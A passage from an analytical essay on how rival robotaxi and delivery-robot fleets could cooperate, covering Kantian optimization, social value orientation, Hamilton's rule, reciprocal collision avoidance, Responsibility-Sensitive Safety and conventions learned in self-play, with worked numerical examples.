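A selfish partner will accept the data and send nothing back, gaining 3 while the sharer loses 1. Suppose a fraction k of companies always share, the rest never do, and nobody can tell in advance which kind a partner is. A sharer averages 2k − (1 − k), or 3k − 1, and a withholder averages 3k. Withholders average 1 more than sharers however many companies share. But if sharers can recognise each other and withhold from everybody else, they average 2k and the withholders get nothing.

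Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, proved a general version of both results for a population in which the more successful type spreads. Unlike companies that always share, their Kantian parties allow for the proportion of selfish parties when they can't tell whether a partner is selfish. Even so, they either end up behaving exactly like selfish parties or earn less and disappear. Among robotaxis, disappearing would mean that companies rewrite software that loses them money.

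A signal that identifies cooperative parties helps only until selfish ones imitate it, as Curry and Roemer note. A logo or an unverified "I cooperate" message can be imitated in this way. Remote attestation would be harder to imitate, but it identifies the program a machine is running without guaranteeing how that program will behave.

People exploit machines that they expect to cooperate. *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, from LMU Munich, describes experiments in which participants trusted an AI about as readily as a person but betrayed it much more often. According to LMU's *Philosophy*, people in the United States and Europe did this significantly more than people in Japan. These were people playing against machines, but the developers of rival fleets may feel the same temptation.

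Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, suggest a defence for actions that come in amounts, such as the number of road scans a fleet uploads in an hour. In Roemer's second version of the Kantian question, which applies to these actions, each party considers whether it would want everyone to multiply their amount by the same factor. The parties are in equilibrium when none of them would want a factor other than 1.

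To see how exploitation arises, suppose each scan is worth 1 to the company that uploads it and 1 to the other company, and uploading x scans costs the uploader x²/2. A selfish company uploads 1 scan, because uploading more would add more to its costs than to its gains. If both do this, each gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If both upload 2 scans, each gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is the best they can do together.

When a Kantian company meets a selfish one, it imagines both contributions growing by the same factor. It therefore counts on extra scans that the selfish company will never upload, and contributes about 1.62 scans itself. Sloev and Lianos avoid this by applying the factor only to effort above the selfish level. The selfish company's extra effort is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so the Kantian company no longer expects more from its partner and also uploads 1 scan.

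| Pairing | Factor applied to all effort | Factor applied to effort above the selfish level |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantian companies | 2 each | 2 each |
| One Kantian, one selfish | Kantian 1.31, selfish 2.12 | 1.5 each |
| Two selfish companies | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

With the adjustment, a Kantian company never does worse than a selfish one, and it does better whenever it meets another Kantian. Sloev and Lianos have to assume that two Kantian companies settle on the better of two equilibria, because making no extra effort also passes the test. A company would also have to know how much its partner contributes, which seems feasible when companies share a map that records who uploaded what, but much less feasible when two cars have a second to decide.

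As a safeguard, Loke's rule lets a machine stop cooperating when problems arise. When companies share data, cooperating first wastes one upload on each partner that sends nothing back, which is probably acceptable if enough others respond. But on a narrow street, a vehicle can lose the most on its first attempt, before it has a reason to stop cooperating.

### The narrow street in seconds

Two cars that meet head-on between rows of parked vehicles are playing Chicken. The numbers below are seconds lost, so lower is better, and the row car's number is again listed first.

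| | Other car yields | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Yields** | 40, 40 | 20, 0 |
| **Goes** | 0, 20 | 120, 120 |

If "cooperate" means yield, the maxim makes both cars yield, and each loses 40 seconds while the gap stands empty. Asking the Kantian question also leads both cars to yield when "yield" and "go" are the only options, because each loses 40 seconds if both yield and 120 if both go. When both yield, the cars lose 80 seconds in total, compared with 20 if one had gone and the other had yielded.

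Choosing at random helps slightly. If each car yields with probability p, each loses on average

40p² + 20p(1 − p) + 120(1 − p)² = 140p² − 220p + 120 seconds.

The average time lost is lowest, at about 33.6 seconds per car, when each car yields with probability p = 220/280 = 11/14. Both cars still yield in about 62% of meetings, and neither yields in nearly 5%.

Selfish cars do almost as well. In one equilibrium, each yields just often enough that the other loses the same average time whether it yields or goes. If the other car yields with probability p, a car loses an average of 20 + 20p seconds by yielding and 120(1 − p) seconds by going. These are equal when p = 5/7, and each car then loses about 34.3 seconds. The Kantian probability of 11/14 therefore saves each car about 0.7 seconds, and a rival can exploit it. Against a car that yields with that probability, a car that always goes loses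 25.7 seconds on average and makes the other lose 41.4.

Roemer proves that the Kantian answer to Chicken is efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. But he assumes that a party does better when both yield than when it yields alone. On this street a car does worse when both yield, because the two cars then have to sort out who moves first. If one car always yielded and the other always went, the first would lose 20 seconds and the second none, so both would be better off than at 33.6 seconds.

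The maxim that everyone adopts must therefore assign roles, as in "the car closer to a passing place backs up". All cars can follow this rule even though the two cars in any meeting do different things. A car that has each role half the time loses 10 seconds per meeting on average. Neither car gains by breaking the rule alone. The car that should yield would lose 120 seconds instead of 20 by going, and the car with priority would lose 40 instead of 0 by yielding.

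Roemer reasons similarly about a game in which a coin toss decides which of two people will divide a dollar. A Kantian player chooses a strategy before the toss, when either person could end up in charge, and divides the dollar equally. Robotaxi companies could choose a street rule in the same way, since a company's car may be near the passing place one day and in the middle of the block the next.

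The rule works only when both cars agree which of them is closer to the passing place. If they disagree in one meeting out of ten, and half of those meetings end with both yielding and half with neither, the average loss rises from 10 seconds to 17. That is still about half the average loss from random choice. The rule keeps its advantage until the cars disagree in about a third of all meetings.

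Machines also need assigned roles for what to do when cooperation fails. If two cars with the same software both yield, and the software treats cooperation as having failed after five seconds, they will drive forward at the same moment. If a company's cars always back out when a rival's cars ignore the rule, the rival's developers have a reason to keep ignoring it.

### When the parties are not alike

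The Kantian question has a clear answer when the parties could swap places without changing the game. If they can't, Roemer notes, a simple Kantian equilibrium typically does not exist. For example, two companies that must agree on one message format may each want everyone to use its own. Roemer relabels the options in a similar game as "my favourite" and "your favourite", so that both parties choose from the same list. Even then, if both must choose "my favourite" with the same probability, the best such probability sometimes leaves both worse off than another arrangement would.

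When the decision is how much to do, asking whether everyone should change their effort by the same factor works better when participants differ. Curry and Roemer describe fishers who share a lake but have different preferences about fish and work. Selfish fishers overfish because each ignores how an extra hour reduces the others' catch. If each changes their hours only by a factor they would want everyone to apply, the result is efficient, even though some fish longer than others. Delivery companies that crowd a pavement have a similar problem. A company with 40 robots and one with 10 could each consider whether it would want every fleet to grow by a tenth. But the fishers' result depends on each catch being proportional to the hours worked, and a company's deliveries may not rise in proportion to its number of robots.

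Rules that assign roles can also favour one side. "Empty vehicles yield to occupied ones" might suit two taxi companies that are busy at the same times, but a company running driverless delivery vans would always have to yield, losing 20 seconds at every narrow gap. It might reluctantly accept this because it would lose 34 seconds if there were no rule, but it would have good reason to argue for a rule about passing places instead.

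Loke is unsure whether the Kantian question works when "all of us" includes humans, because a machine might not be able to answer it adequately. A pedestrian in the gap could be injured, not just delayed by 20 seconds, and an action that suits two cars may not suit someone on foot.

### What the machine owes its owner

An owner might object that it bought a machine to serve its own interests, not a competitor's. This objection is weak on the narrow street, where the rule with roles reduces the owner's average loss from 34 seconds to 10. It is much stronger when the machine sends data to a company that never sends any back, because the owner loses 1 every time and gets nothing. Loke distinguishes rational cooperation from cooperation that is ethical but makes the cooperator worse off, and leaves the second kind for future research.

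An owner can reasonably accept losses on particular occasions if the rule benefits the owner over many of them. A robotaxi passenger may lose 20 seconds at a gap because the company's cars follow a rule that saves its passengers time overall. This argument does not extend to sacrifices that no other company ever reciprocates. A company could still choose to make them, but it should set a limit, and it needs a reason other than the Kantian question, which concerns only the owner's payoff.

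### Whether this is Kant, and whether it is morality

Kant's test applies to the maxim behind an action, while Roemer's question is used to choose the action itself. Roemer accepted this distinction in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* and admitted that he had been ambiguous about whether his approach was rational or moral. The motives also differ, since Kant gave moral worth to actions done from duty, whereas Roemer's Kantian player wants everyone to cooperate because that is best for the player.

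Some researchers aim to program something closer to Kant's own ethics. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to express a version of it in deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory and permitted. Machines would have to obey principles of universalization and autonomy, the second of which has no counterpart in Roemer's question. Whether the reasoning is faithful to Kant matters little for two cars at a gap, because the seconds saved are the same. It matters more for Loke's claim that a machine that does not cooperate is behaving unethically, because a payoff table cannot establish that.

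Loke connects cooperation with morality through Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation (this is not the Curry who wrote with Roemer). The theory predicts that people will regard behaviour as morally good when it solves a cooperation problem. Loke suggests that cooperating machines might then count as moral machines in some way, though he says the idea needs more thought.

If Curry is right, people who watch one robotaxi back up for another will tend to approve, which gives companies a commercial reason to build cars that do so. But predicting this approval does not show that it is justified, or that the car deserves any credit. Pedestrians also have no reason to call cooperation between two fleets moral when it comes at their expense.

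## Counting another machine's interests

A machine that chooses its actions using the Kantian question still counts only its own owner's payoff. Developers can also include the other machine's payoff in the score their software is designed to increase, but they then have to decide how much weight to give it.

### An angle between two payoffs

Social value orientation, or SVO, expresses this weight as an angle. Psychologists developed it in the 1970s to describe how people divide benefits between themselves and others. A machine with the angle φ scores each possible action as

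score = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff.

At 0° the machine counts only its own payoff, because the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0. At 45° it counts both payoffs equally, and at 90° it counts only the other party's. With a negative angle, the score rises when the other party's payoff falls.

Suppose a robotaxi could let another company's car merge in front of it, which would delay the robotaxi by 2 seconds and save the other car 6. Letting the car in scores −2 cos φ + 6 sin φ, and driving on scores 0. The robotaxi therefore yields when tan φ is greater than 2/6, or when φ is above about 18°. Yielding scores −0.9 at 10°, so the robotaxi drives on, and 1.3 at 30°, so it yields. In general, a machine helps when tan φ is greater than its own loss divided by the other party's gain. At 45°, it helps whenever the other party's gain is larger than its own loss.

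The same threshold applies to the two companies in the Prisoner's Dilemma over shared data, where sharing lowered the sender's payoff by 1 and raised the receiver's by 3. If both companies' software has an angle above 18°, sharing scores higher whatever the other company does. This removes the dilemma for the software but not for the owners, whose own payoffs haven't changed.

The result also depends on whose payoffs the developers include. If four cars are following the robotaxi and each loses 2 seconds when it slows down, they lose 8 seconds in total, while the merging car gains 6. Software that counts all five cars would not yield at any angle from 0° to 90°. Software that counts only the merging car would yield at 45°, even though this would cause the five cars a net loss of 2 seconds.

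### Altruism at the motorway ramp

Much of the research on giving vehicles a social value orientation (SVO) simulates motorway merging. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated four autonomous vehicles and 20 human drivers on a motorway while another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. The autonomous vehicles learned by trial and error, with a reward that combined their own driving performance with that of the vehicles around them. The autonomous vehicles shared sensor data but not their plans.

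Crashes occurred in 12.8% of test runs when all the autonomous vehicles were altruistic and in 74.5% when only one was. The average distance travelled also fell, from 334 metres to 269. These crash rates are no guide to real roads, because vehicles in the simulator could not stop. A car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the ramp, which accounts for nearly all the crashes. Toghi and colleagues also designed the situation so that no single vehicle could open a gap without the others' help.

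The run with one altruist is more instructive for rival companies because it resembles a Stag Hunt. A company whose cars are the only ones to slow down loses time, and the merging car usually fails to get in anyway. The experiment is less informative about two companies that both build altruistic cars, because in the runs where all the autonomous vehicles were altruistic, they were in effect one fleet, with the same neural network and the same angle.

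In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained some vehicles to count only the interests of other autonomous vehicles, and others to count those of human drivers too. The first group let an autonomous car merge in almost every attempt, but a human-driven car failed to merge in most of its attempts. A robotaxi company could similarly train its cars to count only the interests of its own fleet. They would then let each other merge but might not do the same for a competitor's car.

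A third experiment, reported in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), compared selfish vehicles (0°) with altruistic ones (45°). In most runs with selfish vehicles, the merging car crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. With altruistic vehicles, it typically travelled about 450 metres.

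In the experiments on sympathy for human drivers, Toghi and colleagues found that an intermediate level of altruism gave the best results for the whole group. A strongly altruistic vehicle braked and held back the traffic behind it until the merging car was safely in. A mildly altruistic one braked briefly, then sped up and passed. Both let the car in, but the strongly altruistic vehicle travelled less far. The researchers also expected very altruistic vehicles to have trouble learning to drive at all, because their own driving would hardly affect their reward.

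*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) gives figures for both extremes, from a simulation in which the merging car itself had the SVO. The car made 100 merges at each of three SVO angles, joining a lane where three quarters of the drivers were willing to make room. A "conflict" below means that at least one vehicle braked hard.

| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts | 9 | 2 | 7 |
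| Merges far from the centre of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average speed at merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The selfish car often cut in ahead of faster vehicles. The purely altruistic car tended to merge too fast behind the vehicle ahead, because the penalty for going faster than that vehicle was part of the car's own payoff, which is multiplied by zero at 90°. In four of its seven conflicts, it had to brake hard itself. With only 100 merges per angle, the difference between two conflicts and seven could be chance, but the difference in positioning is too large for that. Poots tested no angles in between, so 45° may not be the best one.

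The meaning of 45° also varies between studies. Poots measured the other cars' payoff by the size of the gap, the merging car's position in that gap and its speed relative to the car behind. In the highway experiment with four autonomous vehicles, a bonus for a successful merge outweighed everything else in the reward. A regulator that required every robotaxi to use 45° would achieve little unless it also specified how to measure the payoffs.

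### When both machines try to help

When two altruistic machines meet, each one's effort to help can change what the other needs to do. Calderone and Oishi (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, using games in which each player's cost is a quadratic function of both players' actions. They found that mutual altruism can push the equilibrium towards infinitely large actions, even in simple games.

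A small example shows how. Two delivery robots meet on a pavement, and each pulls aside by some distance. Each does best if it moves 1 metre and the other moves one and a half times as far. If a robot moves x metres and the other moves y, let its cost be

½(y − 1.5x)² + ⅜(x − 1)².

The first term measures how far the other robot's movement is from one and a half times its own. The second measures how far its own movement is from 1 metre. Each robot adds the other's cost to its own, multiplied by tan φ. When both have the same angle, setting the slope of this combined cost to zero gives an equilibrium at which each moves

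x = 0.75 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5 tan φ) metres.

| Angle | tan φ | Distance each robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.5 m |
| 45° | 1 | 0.75 m |
| 63° | 2 | 1.5 m |
| 68° | 2.5 | 3 m |
| 71° | 2.9 | 15 m |

At 45° the robots reach the lowest possible total cost. Above 45°, each tries to move one and a half times as far as the other for the other's benefit, and the distances increase. As the angle φ approaches about 72° (tan φ = 3), the equilibrium distance grows without limit.

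Calderone and Oishi prove that when each party's cost function has a single lowest point, as it does here, an equilibrium with both parties at 45° stays bounded. Without that condition, the equilibrium can become unbounded at lower angles. They also modelled two machines whose paths cross at right angles, with a penalty for getting close. With both at 22.5°, the routes stayed near those of selfish machines. But at two angles, which work out at about 38° and 57°, the equilibrium again became infinite, and the routes were erratic near those angles.

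Real robots have speed limits and pavements have edges, so neither machine would drive infinitely far. The model of crossing paths also rewards distance without limit, whereas a real robot gains nothing from extra room once it can pass safely. Developers could avoid much of the problem by making the benefit level off at that point. The result is still a good reason to test altruistic machines against each other, because tests against selfish traffic would never show the escalation.

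### Relatedness between rivals

Biologists have a rule for when an animal should help another at its own expense. According to Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours helping when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and first cousins 1/8.

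This is the same inequality as the one for SVO, where a machine helps when −c cos φ + b sin φ > 0. Dividing by cos φ gives tan φ × b > c, so tan φ takes the place of relatedness. A machine that treated others as siblings would have an angle of about 27° and let the merging car in, while one that treated them as cousins would have an angle of about 7° and drive on.

Researchers have tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots and used it to decide when one robot should help another. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, let the control programs of simulated foraging robots evolve over many generations. Altruism evolved at about the level of relatedness that the rule predicts. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the rule to robots' decisions about helping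 each other. They measure costs and benefits by progress on tasks instead of reproduction, and relatedness by how important the other robot is.

Two Waymos have a relatedness of 1 from their owner's point of view, because a second saved by either is worth the same to the company. Two rival companies have no such connection by default, but several arrangements could create one:

- **Shared ownership.** A company that owned a fifth of its competitor would receive a fifth of the benefit, so r would be 0.2. That isn't enough for the merge, which needs more than 1/3.
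- **Shared traffic.** A car stuck on a ramp may hold up other vehicles, including some from the helper's own fleet. If they receive half of the time saved, r is at least 0.5.
- **Charges.** A city could bill operators for 40% of the cost of any delay their cars could have prevented more cheaply. Driving on would then cost the robotaxi the equivalent of 2.4 seconds, and yielding would cost 2.

The chance that the other company will return the favour can have the same effect, and it probably matters more than shared ownership for fleets that meet every day. In all these cases, yielding can become the best choice for the owner too, and then it no longer counts as pro-social behaviour. This helps a company that wants its competitors' machines to yield reliably, because their yielding doesn't depend on the competitors' generosity.

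Relatedness between rivals can also be negative. If a passenger books a Waymo next time because their Zoox was late, Waymo gains from the delay. The effect of one merge is surely tiny, but an angle chosen on purely commercial grounds could therefore be slightly below 0°.

### Freeing a stranded robot

Help that makes the helper several minutes late is a harder test of the rule than a merge. A delivery robot might be stuck in a gutter, with a technician two hours away. Another company's robot could push it out but would deliver its own meal ten minutes late. If only time counts, the helper would lose 600 seconds and the stuck robot would gain 7,200, so the helper should push if its angle is above about 5°.

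This calculation leaves out the risks. Suppose the push works only half the time, and there is a 5% chance that the helper also gets stuck for two hours. The expected benefit falls to 3,600 seconds and the helper's expected loss rises to 960 seconds, so the threshold rises to about 15°. The threshold would be higher still if the push could damage either robot, and the owners would have to agree on who pays for repairs.

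Reporting the breakdown takes much less time than a physical rescue. If a message takes one second and brings the technician an hour sooner, even a robot that gives the other machine very little weight, with an angle of a tenth of a degree, should send it. So developers who give little weight to other companies' machines still have a reason to build in reporting, but physical rescue is justified only if that weight is large or the helper is paid.

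The benefit of helping also depends on what others are about to do. If three robots pass the gutter and each calculates that helping is worthwhile, all three may stop when one would have been enough. The second and third then deliver their meals late for no benefit.

### Guessing what the other machine gains

In these examples the payoffs are known, but a real robotaxi has to estimate how much time the other car would save, and sometimes what that car is trying to do. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) brought SVO into robotics to address part of this problem in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*. They inferred human drivers' SVO angles from how they merged or turned left across traffic. The autonomous vehicle then planned its route by computing an equilibrium between itself and the drivers. Accounting for SVO reduced errors in predicting the drivers' movements by 25%.

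A driver's goals are uncertain, and so is the weight the driver gives to others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network*, describe software that estimates both from the driver's movements, since neither can be observed directly. The software updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever explanation better predicted the latest movement.

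For example, suppose a Waymo starts with a 50% estimate that an approaching car is considerate. A considerate car would open a gap 80% of the time and a selfish one 20%. If the car opens a gap, the probability that it is considerate rises to 80%. A second gap, if it is independent evidence, raises it to 94%. But if the car slowed only because a bus had stopped ahead of it, both types would have been equally likely to slow, so the Waymo's estimate should not change.

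A vehicle may also have too little time to learn about another. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, point out that two vehicles at a junction may interact only briefly, and that an aggressive driver isn't necessarily selfish, although aggression and selfishness can look similar from outside. Robotaxis are easier to learn about than people in one respect, because what a Waymo learns from one Zoox probably applies to the next, at least until Zoox updates its software.

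Robots can also use such estimates to hinder each other. In *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) gave simulated robots both a physical goal, such as reaching a place, and a social goal of helping or hindering another robot. Each robot estimates the other's goal and the reward the other would get from reaching it, then acts to raise that reward if it wants to help or lower it if it wants to hinder. The calculation can be repeated at higher levels, where a robot also accounts for the other's social goal.

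Positive angles represent helping another machine, and negative angles represent hindering it. At −18°, a robotaxi would be roughly indifferent between carrying on normally and losing 2 seconds to make a rival lose 6. Helping and hindering need the same software to estimate the other machine's goal, so a company could switch from one to the other by changing the angle's sign. A helpful robot can also hinder by mistake. If a Waymo wrongly predicts that a Zoox will pull over and leaves the kerb clear for it, the Waymo may block the lane the Zoox needs.

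### Who sets the weight

A robotaxi's passenger, developers, operator and city could all have a say in its social value orientation, the angle that represents how much weight it gives another car's interests. They would probably choose different angles. A passenger who is late for a flight would prefer 0°, which gives the other car's interests no weight. A city has to consider the people in both cars, so it would probably favour something nearer 45°, which weighs both cars' interests equally. In practice the operator and developers decide, long before the cars meet.

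Deciding in advance may make people more cooperative. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports experiments with 1,225 participants. The main tasks were social dilemmas about cars, in which people weighed their own interest, such as comfort, against a shared one, such as the environment. Participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle made more cooperative choices than those who decided as if they were driving. The experiments support the explanation that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals. Experience also affected how people programmed their cars, and the difference between programming and acting directly appeared outside driving too.

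Part of this should carry over to robotaxi companies. An engineer who sets a give-way rule in an office has time to think about what happens if every car pushes in, without the pressure of a gap that is about to close. But the participants were individuals who weren't competing for customers. A company that sells fast trips may see the selfish reward more clearly when it programs its cars, because it can add up the seconds they would save by pushing in.

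Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 lets in 50 other vehicles a day and loses 2 seconds each time. The company loses about 28 hours of driving time a day, which a manager looking for savings might well notice. Passengers would not notice the delay, which is 4 seconds per trip if each car makes 25 trips a day. Courtesy at this level is therefore unlikely to drive away many customers, but the company's own managers could still push to reduce it. The experiments don't settle which effect would be stronger. A better test would be a study in which teams set rules for competing fleets and earned money for faster trips.

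### Known altruists and ties

A company that chooses a high angle also has to consider how its rivals will respond once they know. Suppose two companies' cars meet at many merges, and each company's car is the one merging half the time. If both companies' cars yield, each company gains 6 seconds when its car is merging and loses 2 when its car yields, for an average gain of 2 seconds per meeting. If only one company's cars yield, that company loses an average of 1 second per meeting and its rival gains 3. These are the same payoffs as in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to share data.

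The altruistic company's software would not detect a problem, because at 45° it would score each of these meetings as a success whenever the rival gains more than the company loses, as it does here. The rival could also edge into smaller and smaller gaps and record when the altruistic cars stop yielding. Since they all run the same software, the same limit would apply to the whole fleet. One safeguard is to limit how many seconds a car may lose by yielding on a trip. Another is to use a lower angle towards companies that never yield, which requires the fleet to keep records and recognise which company's car it is facing.

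Even when neither side exploits the other, equal weights don't determine who goes first. On the narrow street, two cars at 45° would both count the total time lost, which is the same whichever car backs up. This removes the conflict between their owners' interests from the score but leaves the two outcomes tied. Above 45°, the conflict is reversed, because each car scores higher if it is the one that waits. If their angles differ, they could agree that the car with the larger angle should yield, but neither can see the other's angle. They still need a rule that assigns roles, such as the one about passing places.

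## Giving way without exchanging messages

Machines that cannot exchange messages can still observe each other's movement. In open space, this is often enough for two machines to pass each other without stopping, as long as each one's software is built on the right assumption about how the other will react.

### Splitting a swerve

Suppose two round delivery robots, each with a radius of 0.4 metres, drive almost straight at each other at 1 m/s. Their centres are 4 metres apart, and the robots will touch if the centres come within 0.8 metres of each other. Subtracting one robot's velocity from the other's gives their relative velocity, here 2 m/s. The relative velocities that lead to a collision form a cone. To leave the cone, the robots must change their relative velocity by at least 2 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.4 m/s, almost entirely sideways. This smallest change is usually written u.

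If each robot treats the other as an object that won't react, both swerve by the full 0.4 m/s. They then have more room than they need, so the direct route is safe again and both return to it. That puts them back on a collision course, and they swerve again. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha analysed this oscillation in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008) and proposed that each robot make half the swerve.

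A 2011 version from the same research group lets robot A choose any new velocity v that satisfies

(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0,

where v_A is A's current velocity and n is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of u. In words, A must change its velocity by at least half of u in that direction. The velocities that satisfy the condition fill half of the plane, and A picks the one closest to the velocity that would take it straight to its destination. Robot B follows the same condition with u and n reversed. Adding the two conditions shows that the relative velocity changes by at least u, which takes it out of the cone. In the example, each robot changes its velocity by 0.2 m/s.

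The 2008 paper proves that equal sharing stops the oscillation. Under this rule, the velocities forbidden to a robot form a cone whose tip lies at the average of the two robots' velocities. If the robots change their velocities by equal and opposite amounts, the average stays the same, so the cone doesn't move and the old head-on velocities remain forbidden.

The robots also have to pass on the same side. They do so automatically if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, but robots steering towards different destinations may choose different sides. Van den Berg and colleagues call the result a "reciprocal dance", like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. Their method assumes that each robot can measure the other's position, velocity and exact shape, and they tested it on simulated crowds. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues later applied a hybrid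 version to physical iRobot machines, again without communication.

### When the shares do not add up

Van den Berg and colleagues also allow unequal shares when one robot has priority. One robot makes a share α of the change in velocity and the other makes 1 − α. A robot carrying a hot meal might make a quarter of the change (0.1 m/s) and an empty one three quarters (0.3 m/s). The guarantee holds because the shares add up to 1, but nothing ensures this when two companies choose them separately.

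If the partner does nothing, 0.2 m/s of the change is still missing at the next planning cycle. The cooperative robot then makes half of the missing change, and does the same in each later cycle. If the distance between the robots hardly changes, and each robot returns towards its old path as far as its share allows, every cycle multiplies the missing amount by 1 minus the sum of the shares. The table gives the missing amount in m/s, and a negative number means more room than necessary.

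| Shares | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| ¾ and ¾ | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| ½ and ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ and 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ¼ and ¼ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

One uncooperative robot is therefore tolerable. At ten cycles a second, the part of the velocity change still to be made falls below 0.02 m/s within half a second, although the robots get closer meanwhile and the change they need grows a little. But the cooperative robot makes nearly all of the 0.4 m/s change. A company can spare its own robots detours by setting them to make only a small share of the change, which leaves the rest to a rival's robots. If both companies do this, their robots take longer to get out of each other's way, and in the example they have only 1.6 seconds before they touch.

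Equal sharing can also cause a standoff. If the same robots meet in a passage 1.4 metres wide but need 1.6 metres to pass, they can't swerve around each other, so they have to reduce their closing speed from 2 m/s to zero. If each makes half the change, each slows by 1 m/s and they stop, facing each other. If one robot made the whole change, it would go from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards, and the other could follow it out. Unequal shares would clear the passage, but the formula doesn't determine which robot takes the larger share.

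### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars can't slide sideways like the round robots, and they need longer to stop. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, set out a model for cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It is meant to define when a self-driving car has caused a crash, so that engineers can prove that their car never will.

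RSS formalises five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given and not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For a car following another, the smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the model allows for. During the response time ρ the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a, and after that it brakes at b or more.

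Two cars are travelling at 30 km/h, one behind the other, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The first three terms add up to 15.3 metres, the distance the rear car travels before it stops. The front car stops within 4.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 11 metres. Two cars driving towards each other must both be able to stop, so with the same values they need 30.6 metres.

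These values are only illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, because a car's safety depends on what its developers assumed about other cars. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car in the example would be about 0.9 metres too close. Their paper proves that cars never collide if they all keep to the assumptions and respond as RSS requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm this for movement along the lane.

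Under the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken, a car with priority must sometimes brake for one without it. If a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a second car approaching on green must brake if it has enough distance to stop. RSS also lets a car without priority enter a junction if the car with priority can still stop in time, since otherwise nobody could merge in dense traffic.

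A developer could exploit this by making a car nose into gaps just early enough that others have to brake. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving but permitting them to drive assertively. The calculation doesn't include how long an assertive car delays everyone else.

RSS also doesn't resolve a standoff. When two oncoming cars get too close, both must brake until they stop. Each may then stay where it is or back away, but neither has to move. The proof explicitly covers cars that never get back to a safe distance, and the theorem still holds because they never collide. Two robotaxis could therefore stand facing each other indefinitely without breaking a rule. With the values above, one could creep towards the other until they were about 75 centimetres apart, so the Waymo that edged towards the Zoox in Austin might have complied with RSS for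 much of the time.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which rule out bad events, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. RSS guarantees safety but not liveness, so cars that follow it can still reach a standoff. Preventing a standoff requires a rule that obliges a particular car to move.

### Conventions that emerge from practice

A driving policy (the software that turns what a car observes into its next action) can learn that rule without developers writing it by hand. In self-play, the policy learns by trial and error among copies of itself. Suppose that early in training, the car nearer to a gap happens to go first slightly more often. The car farther away then does better by waiting, and because the same policy controls both cars, training strengthens both habits. Eventually the copies follow a convention that the nearer car goes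 first. If the farther car had happened to go first more often at the start, training might have produced the opposite convention, which could have worked about as well.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow, which places up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. One neural network controls all of them. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training uses no examples of human driving. It rewards the network for reaching destinations, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and penalises it for running red lights or stop signs and for driving jerkily.

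The simulated cars learned zipper merges, in which two queues alternate, although no part of their reward was specifically for taking turns. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After five billion, they could merge, though cars in the far left lane usually failed. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, all the cars got through reliably.

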